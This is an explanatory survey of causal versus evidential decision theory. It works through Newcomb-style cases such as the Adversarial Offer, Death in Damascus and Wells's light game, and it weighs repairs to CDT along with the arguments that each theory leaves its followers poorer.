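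This is a good reply for anyone who thinks the correlation has no cause, but it doesn't cover superdeterminism. On that view the agent's choice of settings is evidence about a list that she can't influence, so her position is the same as in Newcomb's problem. The particles and their common past with her take the predictor's place. Cavalcanti says that superdeterminism has very little credibility, because it requires a conspiracy between the particles and people's choices. So the quantum bets don't need a person to make predictions, but they exploit a causalist only to the extent that she believes something else plays that role.

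### Betting on the past

Ahmed's *Betting on the Past* relies on determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature together settle everything that happens. Alice must take one of two bets on P, the proposition that the past state of the world was such as to cause her to take Bet 2. Bet 1 wins $10 if P is true and loses $1 if P is false, while Bet 2 wins $1 if P is true and loses $10 if P is false. She can't influence the past, and Bet 1 is better whether or not P is true, so CDT seems to recommend it. But if she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1, while if she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. *Decision-making under determinism* traces the problem to what CDT holds fixed. Alice controls neither the past nor the laws, but together they settle what she does, so she can't hold both fixed and still compare her options. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* blames the standard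 account of counterfactuals, on which the laws would have been different if she had chosen differently, and proposes adding impossible worlds to it. *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* (Gallow 2022) offers an account on which neither the laws nor the initial conditions would have been different. According to Fusco, Joyce replies that if determinism is true, one of the options is impossible for Alice and she doesn't really face a decision. Alice's loss also depends on her having to bet. If she followed CDT and could refuse both bets, she would refuse, because once she had settled on Bet 1 she would expect to lose $1.

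In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Adam Elga generalized the challenge by comparing two decisions. In the first, an agent whose evidence favors a certain deterministic theory can bet on it by raising her hand or against it by keeping her hand down. In the second, she gets a small bonus for keeping her hand down, and a large prize if the distant past and the theory's laws together imply that she raises it. A causalist wants to bet on the theory in the first case and take the bonus in the second. As Fusco sets out the proof, no way of supposing that one has acted can support both choices from the same initial probabilities and also rule out contradictory combinations of past, laws and act.

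Fusco answers that the agent acts on different probabilities in the two cases. As she deliberates about the bet on the theory, she can become confident that she will raise her hand, and as she deliberates about the bonus, she becomes confident that she won't. If she faces both decisions at once, the payoffs combine into a single problem, and keeping her hand down no longer dominates unless the bonus is larger than the prize for betting on the theory. This answers Elga's charge that the two choices are inconsistent, but Alice still loses her dollar, because Bet 1 has the higher causal value whatever probability she gives to P.

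## Changing the causal rule so that it stops losing

A causalist can agree that these cases are possible and that buying a box is a mistake, and still want to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. She then needs a new rule that supports both refusing to buy and two-boxing. Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss three candidates, and Solomon defends another. Some recent theories of unstable decisions can also be applied to these cases.

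### Allowing only ratifiable acts

The oldest of these repairs forbids any act that isn't ratifiable. Schwarz says this was a popular addition to CDT in the early 1980s, and illustrates its appeal with an agent who thinks a white box has an even chance of holding a million dollars. If she decided to open it, she would learn that it almost certainly holds one dollar and that a black box holds a thousand. A rational agent should take that information into account before she acts.

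The table evaluates each of the buyer's options in the Adversarial Offer, assuming he has chosen it. In the last two rows, he has a fair coin whose outcome the seller can't predict.

| What he supposes he will do | What it is then worth | Is anything better? |
|---|---|---|
| Buy B1 | −$0.25 | B2, worth at least $1.25 |
| Buy B2 | −$0.25 | B1, worth at least $1.25 |
| Buy nothing | $0 | Either box, worth at least $1.25 |
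| Toss the coin to pick a box | $0.50 | No |
| Toss the coin, if the seller leaves both boxes empty when she expects a toss | −$0.25 at most | Buying nothing, worth $0 |

Tossing the coin is ratifiable, but none of the three pure options is. Once he has decided to toss it, each box is worth $0.50 to him, the same as the toss, so he has no reason to change his mind. This rule therefore requires him to toss the coin, whereas orthodox CDT only permits it. The rule also works if B1 always holds an extra cent. He then buys B1 slightly more than half the time, and if the seller's guesses follow his odds, she expects him to buy B1 just often enough to cancel out the extra cent.

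The seller can defeat this repair by leaving both boxes empty whenever she predicts that the buyer will randomize, as in the last row. A buyer who has decided to randomize would then prefer to decline, so no option is ratifiable and the rule selects none. A ratificationist could reply that the buyer can hide even the fact that he is randomizing. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the ratificationist might as well claim that Newcomb-type cases are impossible or irrelevant.

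The rule can also give bad advice when it does give some. *Tournament Decision Theory* describes a case called Reunion in Babylon, in which Death's relatives are waiting in a third city:

| | Death predicted Aleppo | Death predicted Damascus | Death predicted Babylon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in Aleppo | 100 | 1,100 | −1 |
| Go to Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | −1 |
| Go to Babylon | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Babylon is never better than the other cities and is usually much worse. But if Death never errs and the traveler has no coin, Babylon is her only ratifiable choice, because once she has decided to go there, every city is worth −1. She could first discard any option that is never better than another, but that wouldn't help if dying in Babylon were slightly less unpleasant when Death expected her there. Babylon would then be the best option in that state, and she would have to keep it.

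### Following a plan fixed in advance

The buyer in the opt-out case pays $0.20 on Monday because he can't trust himself to refuse to buy on Tuesday. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a rule they call policy-CDT, which tells him to do on Tuesday whatever he would have committed to on Monday if he could have. On Monday he has four plans: pay to opt out, buy B1, buy B2, or refuse everything. Refusing everything dominates paying to opt out, so he doesn't pay the $0.20.

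On Monday, the plan of buying a box still has a higher causal value for him than refusing everything. Under the new rule, he therefore declines to opt out and buys a box, which avoids a sure loss of $0.20 but loses him $0.25 on average.

Similarly, in Two Rooms, the plan with the highest causal value is to enter Room 2 and take one of the Frustrater's boxes. An agent who follows policy-CDT does this and averages $7.50 if the predictor is right 90% of the time, whereas an ordinary causalist would take the $35 in Room 1.

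In the plain Adversarial Offer, the buyer makes only one decision, so he has no earlier plan to follow and still buys a box. He would decline if he could have fixed his plan before the seller made her prediction, because his plan would then have influenced what she put in the boxes. Committing to buy either box would be worth −$0.25, and committing to buy nothing would be worth $0. But an agent who could fix a plan before the prediction in Newcomb's problem would commit to taking one box.

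Oesterheld and Conitzer illustrate this with an example. On Thursday, an agent decides whether to eat a peppermint. On Friday a predictor scans her brain, and on Saturday she faces Newcomb's problem. If policy-CDT tells her to follow the plan she would have chosen before her first decision, she has to take one box on Saturday. If she had never been offered the peppermint, her first decision would come after the scan, and she would take both boxes. This version of policy-CDT therefore violates what Edward McClennen called separability, the condition that what an agent should do now doesn't depend on which decisions she has already faced.

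Offering the buyer a mint before Sunday would also save him from the Adversarial Offer. But the rule protects him only if he plans before the prediction is made, and an agent who does that in Newcomb's problem is made to one-box by the same rule, so it doesn't give the causalist both of the verdicts she wants.

Another problem arises when the buyer's wife makes Monday's choice. If a plan covers only one person's choices, she pays the twenty cents because she foresees that he will buy a box. If it covers both of their choices, they refuse to pay, but then the causalist has to explain when two people's choices belong to the same plan. Oesterheld and Conitzer don't see how policy-CDT should handle this.

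### Imprecise credences and the worst case

The proof that CDT recommends a purchase assumes that the buyer assigns a single probability to each prediction the seller might have made. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that this may be unrealistic, and that the buyer might instead consider several sets of probabilities. He could then calculate each option's expected value under every set and choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Economists call this the maxmin criterion.

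Suppose he takes two possibilities seriously. Either B1 has a 0.25 chance of holding money and B2 has a 0.75 chance, or the other way round:

| | B1 is probably empty | B2 is probably empty | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy B1 | −$0.25 | $1.25 | −$0.25 |
| Buy B2 | $1.25 | −$0.25 | −$0.25 |
| Buy nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

He buys nothing, and since he can foresee this on Monday, he doesn't pay to opt out either. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If his probability that the million is there ranges from 0.01 to 0.99, taking one box is worth $10,000 at worst, and taking both is worth $11,000 at worst. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more at every probability in the range, so its worst case is also $1,000 better. For the same reason, the rule never recommends a dominated option.

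But he declines only if, for each box, his range of probabilities that it holds money extends below one third. If the range for each box were only 0.4 to 0.6, he would expect to gain at least 0.4 × $3 − $1 = $0.20 from buying either, so he would buy one.

He also has to ignore the evidence that his own decision gives him about the seller's prediction. Once he has settled on declining, he should think that the seller probably expected this. Every set of probabilities he considers then gives each box at least a 0.75 chance of holding money, so each box is worth $1.25 or more even in the worst case, and he wants to buy again. The repair therefore suits a causalist who agrees with Borchert that confidence about one's own choice shouldn't guide a decision, but it doesn't help one who follows Joyce and updates while she deliberates.

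#### Death's coin and the cost of imprecision

The same rule can tell the traveler in Dicing with Death to buy the merchant's coin. As before, Aleppo is worth 10 × *p* to her, Damascus 10 × (1 − *p*) and the coin 5 − *d*, where *p* is the probability that Death is in Damascus and *d* is the fee. The most she will pay depends on her range for *p*:

| Range for *p* | Aleppo at worst | Damascus at worst | Fee below which she buys the coin |
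|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 6 | 1 | She never buys it |

She will buy the coin at some price if her range includes probabilities both above and below one half. With the widest range in the table, she pays as much as an evidentialist who thinks Death is right 99% of the time. A fair coin limits how badly she can do when she doesn't trust any single estimate of where Death is, so she has a reason to toss one that she wouldn't have under orthodox CDT.

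However, she may want another toss after the first. Suppose the coin lands heads, and the merchant unexpectedly lets her pay for another toss instead of going to Aleppo. If she has no idea how Death picks a city when he can only guess, Aleppo still looks terrible in the worst case and another toss is still worth 5 − *d*. So she pays again, though the second toss doesn't improve her chances, and she would pay a third time for the same reason.

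Giving up precise credences has drawbacks in ordinary betting too. B1 and B2 are roughly complementary bets, since for the causalist at least one of them always pays. An agent who maximizes expected utility with a single set of probabilities always accepts one of two such bets if the prices are low enough, which the seller exploits. Some philosophers think that any rational agent should accept one. Seamus Bradley, whom Oesterheld and Conitzer cite, disagrees and argues that refusing both can protect an agent with imprecise probabilities from Dutch books.

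But refusing both can also cost her a guaranteed profit. For example, someone might offer her a $1 ticket that pays $3 if it rains, and later a $1 ticket that pays $3 if it doesn't. Her probability for rain ranges from 0.25 to 0.75, so at worst she expects to lose $0.25 on each ticket. She refuses both unless she knows about the second when she is offered the first, although together they would have made her $1 whatever the weather.

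The rule does even worse in Psycho-Insurance, where the agent foresees that she will bet on the predictor whether or not she presses the button. Pressing is therefore worth −$0.50 for certain, and not pressing is worth $0.50 − $2 × *q*, where *q* is the probability that he expected her to press. If *q* can be anything from 0.01 to 0.99, not pressing is worth −$1.48 at worst.

So she presses the button, takes the bet and is certain to lose fifty cents. An orthodox causalist presses only if her single probability *q* is above one half, whereas an agent who considers the worst case presses whenever her range *includes* a probability above one half. If she hadn't looked ahead, she would have valued pressing at −$0.98 in the worst case and wouldn't have pressed. The change that protects her from Oesterheld and Conitzer's seller therefore makes her more vulnerable to Ahmed's Dutch book.

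### Aversion to risk

Solomon's defense keeps precise credences but makes the agent risk-averse. If she squares probabilities, as in the earlier calculations, she can take the Frustrater's envelope, and she enters Room 2 if she is sure she will take it. Solomon doesn't claim that everyone must take the envelope. He argues that the only reason to take it regardless of one's attitude to risk is that people who take a box average less than $40, and a causalist already rejects that kind of reason in Newcomb's problem.

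He also applies the idea to Egan's Psychopath Button. Pressing is worth 100 if Paul is not a psychopath and −1,000 if he is, and doing nothing is worth 0. If Paul is 95% confident that he isn't one, the two calculations are:

Risk-neutral: 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45

Risk-averse: −1,000 + 1,100 × 0.95² = −7.25

The risk-averse Paul doesn't press, and his decision is stable because it gives him no reason to doubt that he is sane.

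Squaring probabilities isn't nearly enough to make declining stable in the Adversarial Offer. If the seller's errors fall evenly, a buyer who has decided to decline would have to raise probabilities to about the ninth power to value each box at less than a dollar. He would then value an even chance of winning $100 at about twenty cents. The seller could still tempt him by raising the prize to $3.90, and she would make an average profit of two and a half cents per sale.

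Solomon concedes that aversion to risk doesn't help in Dicing with Death. The traveler can go to either city or buy the coin, and all three options have the same worst outcome. When she thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, they also seem to give her the same chance of living. She is then indifferent if the coin is free, and refuses it if there is any fee. Solomon thinks indifference is plausible here. If the traveler picks a city, her chance of dying is already either 0 or 1, and the coin would change it to one half, which seems as likely to hurt her as to help her. But the coin seems as likely to hurt as to help only if she ignores what her choice is evidence of. If Death is right 99% of the time, then among 100 travelers who pick a city, about 99 would have improved their chances by using the coin.

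Solomon counts this limitation in his favor, since a theory that explained away every objection to CDT would be suspicious. But causalists still need a different answer to Ahmed. In Two Rooms, causalists who think risk aversion is irrational can't use Solomon's defense, and Solomon doesn't see how they could attribute the intuition against Room 1 to risk aversion.

The general cost of the theory shows up in an older puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais. An agent draws one of 100 tickets and chooses first between gambles L1 and L2, and then, in a separate decision, between R1 and R2:

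| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 | Expected utility | Value with squared probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1.09 | 0.9901 |
| L2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| R1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| R2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.0121 |

Many people prefer the certainty of L2 to L1 but prefer R1 to R2, and squaring probabilities produces the same preferences. The two decisions differ only in what tickets 12–100 pay, and within each decision those tickets pay the same whichever gamble the agent picks. These preferences therefore violate Leonard Savage's Sure Thing Principle. Under that principle, states in which two options have the same outcome shouldn't affect which option is better. A causalist who adopts Solomon's repair has to give up this principle.

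### Comparing each option with its rivals

*Tournament Decision Theory* proposes a different repair, in which each option plays a match against every other option. Each match uses CDT to compare the two options twice, first supposing that the agent has chosen one of them and then supposing that she has chosen the other. An option's total is the sum of its margins over its opponent in the two comparisons, where a margin is negative if CDT ranks the option lower. The option with the higher total wins the match. In the simplest version, the permissible options are the smallest group whose members all beat every option outside it.

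Under this rule, the agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whether we suppose she has chosen one box or two. In Dicing with Death, let *d* be the price of the coin, and assume that Death never errs except about the coin. If the traveler has chosen Aleppo, the coin is worth 5 − *d* more than Aleppo, and if she has chosen the coin, it is worth *d* less than Aleppo. The coin's total lead over Aleppo is therefore 5 − 2*d*. Its lead over Damascus is the same, so she buys the coin at any price below 2.5.

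The theory gets both of those cases right by its own standards, but it fails in the Adversarial Offer. If the buyer has chosen B1, it is worth $0.25 less than declining. If he has chosen to decline, B1 is worth at least $1.25 more than declining. B1 therefore beats declining by at least a dollar in total, and so does B2. The two boxes tie, and the buyer has to take one. Even if the seller never erred, B1 would beat declining by a dollar, and the buyer would pay for a box certain to be empty.

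Graded ratifiability does better here. In one version, the buyer supposes he has chosen each option in turn, compares it on that supposition with its strongest rival, and picks the option that compares best. If the seller's errors are spread evenly, declining is $1.63 worse than its strongest rival and each box is $1.88 worse, so he declines. But if the seller's mistakes about buyers always name the other box, each box is only $1.50 worse, so he buys.

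Under the same version, the traveler should buy Death's coin, but the merchant can overcharge her. If Death predicts everything except the coin perfectly, picking a city leaves her 10 worse off than she would have been in the other one, while buying the coin leaves her only *d* worse off than going straight to a city. She would therefore pay 9 for an even chance of keeping a life worth 10. That chance is worth only 5, so on average she would end up 4 worse off than if she had picked a city and died.

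Spencer (2023) objects to graded ratifiability on other grounds in *Can It Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best?* He thinks an agent may always choose the option she knows to be best, and graded ratifiability sometimes forbids this. A case from *Tournament Decision Theory* shows the conflict. If a predictor foresaw that the agent would take box A, he put $10,000 in it and left B empty. If he foresaw that she would take B, he put $1,000 in it, left A empty and paid a million dollars into her bank account. Suppose the predictor never errs and the agent knows that she will take B. She then knows that B is the better box, but graded ratifiability requires her to take A, because A is better by $10,000 when he predicts A, while B is better by only $1,000 when he predicts B.

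Gallow argues that any plausible theory whose advice doesn't change as the agent makes up her mind must violate the Sure Thing Principle. If he is right, a causalist who wants stable advice has to give up that principle even if she is indifferent to risk.

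## Whether the cases are unfair, and how evidentialists lose money too

A causalist unconvinced by these revisions can keep the original rule and deny that losing money counts against it. Causalists have long answered a similar complaint from one-boxers, who ask why two-boxers aren't rich if they're so smart. The best-known reply is David Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981).

### Riches reserved for the irrational

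Lewis, a two-boxer, answers that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because the opaque box was already empty when they chose. He says the riches were "reserved for the irrational". According to Oesterheld and Conitzer, Joyce similarly answers that a two-boxer makes the best of her situation, which includes whatever is already in the box.

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, points out that Newcomb's predictor pays people he expects to take one box, whatever theory leads them to it. Greene agrees that a game that paid people simply for being evidentialists would be a worthless test. Any theory does badly when people are rewarded just for following its rivals. Such a game would be like a drug trial in which someone poisoned every patient who got the real drug.

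The better version of the reply is that a difference in average wealth is evidence about who chose rationally only if everyone had the same opportunities. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells (2019) imagines a game in which an observer looked at the player yesterday and put a million dollars in the opaque box if he judged that she had blue eyes. A blue-eyed player who takes only the opaque box every month grows rich, while a green-eyed player who takes both makes $1,000 a month. Nobody would infer that it is wise to leave the $1,000 behind. Wells thinks Newcomb's problem is similar. Suppose the predictor relies on a brain scan, and one-boxers tend to have some neural feature that two-boxers lack. Only people with the feature then regularly get a chance at a million dollars.

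Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, calls this the opportunity defense and argues that some philosophers can't use it. In a Frankfurt case, someone stands ready to force an agent to act in a certain way but never has to, because the agent does it of her own accord. Advocates of these cases typically claim that she has no opportunity to do otherwise. Ahmed argues that anyone who accepts that claim must give up the opportunity defense. Even if he is right, philosophers who reject the claim can still use the defense.

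Lewis did not expect his reply to convince evidentialists. He wondered whether they would at least have to admit that a good enough predictor can reward irrational choices, whatever rationality turns out to be. He imagined a predictor who leaves the million for people he expects to do whatever EDT considers irrational. If that is taking one box, then taking one box is excellent evidence of a million, so EDT recommends it and it isn't irrational by EDT's standard after all. The same problem arises if EDT considers taking both boxes irrational. If EDT ranks the two choices equally, neither is irrational and the predictor never leaves the million, but then taking both is worth $1,000 more, so they aren't equal. The game is therefore impossible, and an evidentialist can never expect, when she chooses, that the choice she thinks irrational will be the one that makes people rich. Lewis concluded,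 with regret, that the argument was a standoff.

### The buyer who could have declined

Oesterheld and Conitzer designed the Adversarial Offer to get past this disagreement. Their buyer pays for a box even though he could decline and lose nothing.

The offer doesn't single out causalists, because the seller fills the boxes according to what she expects the buyer to do. An evidentialist who bought a box for some reason would lose as much on average as a causalist.

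If the seller predicts correctly, buyers do have poorer opportunities than people who decline, as the opportunity defense claims, but this doesn't explain why they end up with less money. Someone who declines faces two boxes with $3 in each, while someone who buys B1 faces only one full box. People who decline don't use their better opportunities, because declining brings $0 whatever the boxes hold. The buyer could have had the same $0 by declining.

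Joyce's defense, that a two-boxer always gets the most her boxes allow, doesn't fit the buyer either. If B1 is empty and B2 is full, someone who buys B1 loses a dollar, when he could have gained $2 by buying B2 or kept his dollar by declining. The buyer picks an empty box three times in four.

A case from Elga (2020), in *Newcomb University*, a short philosophical play, shows what a causalist can still excuse. Professor Causey works in a building full of electrical outlets that scan people's brains as they approach. Each outlet then sets itself according to what it predicts:

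| | It predicted that he would touch it | It predicted that he wouldn't |
|---|---|---|
| He touches it | A shock | A pleasant melody |
| He doesn't touch it | A worse shock | Nothing |

Causey puts his finger in every outlet and gets a shock every time, while visitors who leave the outlets alone feel nothing. This looks foolish, but he can say that each outlet was going to shock him anyway and that he chose the milder shock. The buyer in the Adversarial Offer can't defend himself this way, because he would have kept his dollar if he had declined.

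Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore rebut the charge of unfairness. A causalist can still say that the buyer didn't know which box was empty and did well by his own estimates, or agree with Schwarz that CDT never told him to buy. But neither reply depends on whether the seller treated the buyer fairly.

### The Yankees and the Red Sox

If voluntary losses count against CDT, they should count against EDT too, and several philosophers have tried to construct them. Frank Arntzenius proposed an early case in 2008, which Wells reproduces. The Yankees and the Red Sox play a long series of baseball games, and the Yankees win 90% of them. Before each game an agent must take one of two bets:

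| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | $1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | $2 |

Before she bets, a predictor who is never wrong tells her whether she will win or lose. If he says she will win, a bet on the Yankees is worth $1 to an evidentialist and a bet on the Red Sox $2. If he says she will lose, the Yankees are worth −$2 and the Red Sox −$1. She backs the Red Sox in both cases, although they are much the weaker team. Her average result per game is:

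0.1 × $2 − 0.9 × $1 = −$0.70

Someone who always bet on the Yankees would gain $0.70 on average. Arntzenius says that a causalist does this. He assumes that she has no beliefs about which bet she will make, in which case she learns nothing about the game from the predictor's announcement.

Arif Ahmed and Huw Price replied in 2012 that the comparison mixes the points of view before and after the announcement. Before it, EDT recommends betting on the Yankees. After it, people who bet on the Red Sox do better than people who heard the same announcement and bet on the Yankees. Among those told they will win, Red Sox bettors win $2 and Yankees bettors win $1. Among those told they will lose, Red Sox bettors lose $1 and Yankees bettors lose $2. At both times, EDT recommends the bet that does better given the evidence the agent has then.

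This is a fair defense of each bet, but an evidentialist who knows she will hear an announcement before every game still expects to lose seventy cents a game. In Wells's version of the case, she can pay a small fee before the series to keep the predictor quiet, and she does. She then bets on the Yankees and makes money, though she could have done so without paying the fee by ignoring the announcements.

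A better answer is that a causalist has the same trouble. If the predictor says she will lose, the Yankees will win only if she bets on the Red Sox. CDT recommends the Yankees only if she is more than two-thirds confident that they will win, which here means more than two-thirds confident that she will bet on the Red Sox. Once she expects to follow this advice, it changes, as in Death in Damascus. Wells concludes that a causalist who foresees this also pays the fee. Being told that she will win may not help her either, because both bets are then ratifiable, and the best-equilibrium version of CDT picks the Red Sox, since winning that bet pays more.

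So the case doesn't separate the two theories. The evidentialist's seventy-cent loss is also only expected, and it isn't voluntary, since she has to bet on every game.

### Paying not to see a light

Wells wanted a case in which everyone has the same opportunities and the evidentialist still ends up poorer. A distributor tosses a fair coin and puts a check for $6,000 in a box if it lands heads, or an invoice for $4,000 if it lands tails. The agent must accept the box, but she may either take it for free or pay $3,000 for it. Paying gets her nothing extra:

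| | Check | Invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Take the box for free | $6,000 | −$4,000 |
| Pay $3,000 for it | $3,000 | −$7,000 |

A predictor then forecasts whether she will pay for the box, and turns a light on or off. If the box holds the check and he expects her to take it for free, he turns the light on. If the box holds the invoice and he expects her to pay, he turns the light off. Otherwise he tosses a coin. The agent may look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

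Suppose the predictor is never wrong, the light is on, and she pays for the box. He must have expected this, and if the box had held the invoice, he would have turned the light off. So the box holds the check and she gains $3,000. If she takes the box for free, the chance of a check is only two in three. When the light is off, similar reasoning applies. Her evidential values are:

| | Pay for the box | Take it for free |
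|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

If the evidentialist looks at the light, she pays $3,000 for a box she could have had for free, whatever she sees. Before she looks, paying for the box is no evidence about the coin, so she values paying for it at −$2,000 and taking it for free at $1,000. She foresees that she will pay for the box if she looks, so she pays the $2,000 fee to avoid looking and takes the box for free, losing $1,000 on average. The causalist looks at the light, takes the box for free whatever she sees, and gains $1,000 on average.

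Wells rejects EDT because of this case. The coin flip is the same for everyone, so the evidentialist can't blame her loss on the boxes she was given. She loses money only in expectation, since half the time the check leaves her $4,000 ahead even after the fee. But in either state she has $2,000 less than if she had looked and taken the box for free.

The case resembles the opt-out version of the Adversarial Offer, in which the buyer pays twenty cents to avoid his own later choice. But the comparison favors the evidentialist, because she has to accept a box that may hold a bill, whereas the causalist can refuse everything and keep all his money. If she could leave at the start for free, she would, because she expects the game to cost her $1,000. An organizer therefore couldn't persuade her to play, but he could still profit from evidentialists who weren't able to leave.

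The predictor must also be very accurate. With these sums, under EDT, she should pay for the box after looking only if he is right at least about 97% of the time, though a less accurate predictor would be enough if the price were lower.

Evidentialists might say that the evidentialist in this case loses only because she can't bind herself to a plan. If she could, she would choose to look and then take the box for free. Wells answers that the causalist can't bind herself either, so that inability can't explain why the causalist does better.

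In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020), Ahmed replies that Wells hasn't described any single decision problem in which evidentialists do worse with the same opportunities. He thinks the example contains four different problems, and that evidentialists do at least as well as causalists in all of them. He also gives a case in which causalists end up worse off despite having equal opportunities. According to Weatherson, Ahmed's main objection to Wells's example is that the evidentialist and the causalist aren't facing the same choice at the first stage. The evidentialist expects to follow EDT later and the causalist expects to follow CDT, so they have different evidence about what will happen.

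Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, accept this reply. Weatherson doesn't, because the players in Newcomb's problem also have different evidence. A two-boxer expects an empty box and a one-boxer expects a full one. If such differences make a comparison unfair, evidentialists can't use their larger winnings in Newcomb's problem to support their theory.

Ahmed's reply also defends the causalist in the opt-out case, who pays on Monday because he expects to follow CDT on Tuesday. In both cases, the reply justifies the payment at the first stage but leaves open whether the later choice is a mistake. The evidentialist has a somewhat better defense of that later choice, because among people who have seen the same light she saw, those who pay for the box do better on average. Nothing comparable happens to the buyer between Monday and Tuesday. But her defense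 would be more convincing if what she saw affected what she does.

### A game in which nobody pays

Weatherson's own example is a guessing game with payoffs in units of value. Someone tosses a fair coin and shows it only to the player, who then says "Up" or "Down". A demon hears her and guesses how the coin landed. He has already predicted, almost without error, what she would say after heads and what she would say after tails. She gets:

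| Coin | She says | He guesses heads | He guesses tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

The demon wants to guess correctly how the coin landed. If he expects her to say "Up" either way, he learns nothing from her answer and guesses at random. After heads, she should say "Up" according to every theory, so the theories can disagree only about what she should say after tails. If she then says "Down", he has almost certainly foreseen it, so he knows the coin landed tails and she gets 44. If she says "Up", he has almost certainly foreseen that and has to guess, so she gets 40 or 28, an average of 34. An evidentialist therefore says "Down". But her different answers always reveal how the coin landed, so she gets only 40 after heads, and her overall average is 42.

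A player who says "Up" both times averages 220 after heads and 34 after tails, or 127 overall. Several causal theories recommend this, including Gallow's. Suppose the coin has landed tails:

| | He expected "Up" after tails | He expected "Down" after tails |
|---|---|---|
| She says "Up" | 34 | 40 |
| She says "Down" | 22 | 44 |

Gallow's rule is in effect to add up each row and choose the one with the larger total, which is "Up", by 74 to 66. Other causalists disagree. Both answers are ratifiable here, and a causalist who selects the best equilibrium chooses "Down" and does no better than the evidentialist.

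The evidentialist in this game earns 85 less on average than she might have, but she doesn't lose money, because nobody hands any over. Ahmed's reply to Wells doesn't help her, because after tails both players have the same evidence. Each knows that she would have said "Up" after heads, and they differ only in what they say now. Before the toss, the evidentialist would pay up to 85 to be bound to saying "Up", provided the demon took the binding into account.

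Weatherson wants to show that an evidentialist can't consistently defend EDT by saying that its followers end up richer; he doesn't treat the case as a refutation of EDT. Changing the payoff of 400 to any amount strictly between 0 and 60 leaves each theory's advice the same but gives the evidentialist the higher average. That payoff is available only after heads, when the two theories agree. So which theory makes its followers richer depends on an amount that is irrelevant, on either theory, to the choice they disagree about.

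### A dollar for more bad news

Isaacs and Levinstein give the strongest argument that EDT loses money. Lewis had objected that EDT recommends an irrational policy of managing the news, in which an agent acts to get good news instead of good results. Isaacs and Levinstein think he was right, but that Newcomb's problem doesn't prove it, because other theories recommend one-boxing for different reasons.

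In their example, kidnappers toss a fair coin to decide whether to free their prisoner, John (heads), or torture him (tails). Before doing either, they put him through two rounds with a colored light. If the coin landed tails, the light is red with probability 0.9 and green with probability 0.1. If it landed heads, these probabilities are reversed. Each time John sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure that the light is red in any later round. The kidnappers erase his memory after each round, so he never knows which round he is in. He is certain that he makes the same choice whenever he sees red.

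Paying can't affect the coin. But if he pays now, that is evidence that he also paid in the first round, if this is the second. The red light he is looking at may then be one he paid for, in which case it tells him little about his fate. Suppose a thousand prisoners always pay and another thousand never do:

| | Always pay | Never pay |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoners whom the kidnappers torture | 500 | 500 |
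| Red lights seen by those prisoners | 945 | 900 |
| Red lights seen by the others | 145 | 100 |
| Share of red lights that precede torture | 86.7% | 90% |

An evidentialist who sees red compares the last two figures. Paying lowers his probability of torture by about three percentage points, which is easily worth a dollar to him, so he pays. But the kidnappers torture prisoners who pay just as often as those who don't. Paying only gets prisoners more false alarms, which make each alarm weaker evidence of torture.

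The result depends on how John should reason about which round he is in. Some philosophers hold that evidence about which round he is in should never change his beliefs about what the world is like, so he learns from seeing red only that the light is red at least once. On this view, his probability of torture is about 84% whether or not he pays, so he keeps his dollar. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid the dispute by adding a second coin, which makes one of the two lights bright and the other dim, so no prisoner has the same experience twice. They say all the major views then give the figures in the table.

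John loses a dollar for certain each time he pays, and he could have refused at no cost. This meets Oesterheld and Conitzer's standard for a voluntary loss, and the kidnappers don't have to predict anything. The evidentialist can't say that paying brings better opportunities, because payers and non-payers face the same risk. If asked before the first round, John would agree that paying was pointless, since the chance of torture was one half under either policy.

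Isaacs and Levinstein concede that a version of EDT that allowed only ratifiable acts would probably refuse to pay, though they doubt that such a requirement is acceptable. Ahmed has argued that a theory deserves to be called ostrich-like only if it recommends changing one's beliefs directly, for instance by taking a pill that makes everything seem fine. Isaacs and Levinstein agree that EDT doesn't recommend the pill. But this dispute is about a label, and John loses a dollar whether or not the label applies.

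Vincent Conitzer, who later helped devise the Adversarial Offer, published a Dutch book against evidentialists in 2015. He based it on the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters wake a woman once or twice, depending on a coin toss, and erase her memory of any earlier waking. Like John, she doesn't know which occasion she is in, and her choice now is evidence about her choice on another occasion. This objection, that evidentialists face a sure loss, is as strong as the one Oesterheld and Conitzer raise against CDT with the opt-out. They acknowledge it in their paper as one of several cases in which EDT is inconsistent over time.

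So evidentialists can lose money too, but the cases against them need more unusual conditions than the Adversarial Offer, which requires only a seller who predicts a little better than chance. John's case and Sleeping Beauty both depend on erased memories, which a bookmaker would find hard to arrange for ordinary customers.

### Can success rank theories?

Greene thinks success should matter to decision theory, but denies that the one-boxers' millions vindicate EDT, because their success doesn't carry over to other cases. If both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, evidentialists and causalists alike take the two boxes, and they usually find that the predictor has left them no million. Someone who followed a theory that required taking only one box even then would usually get the million.

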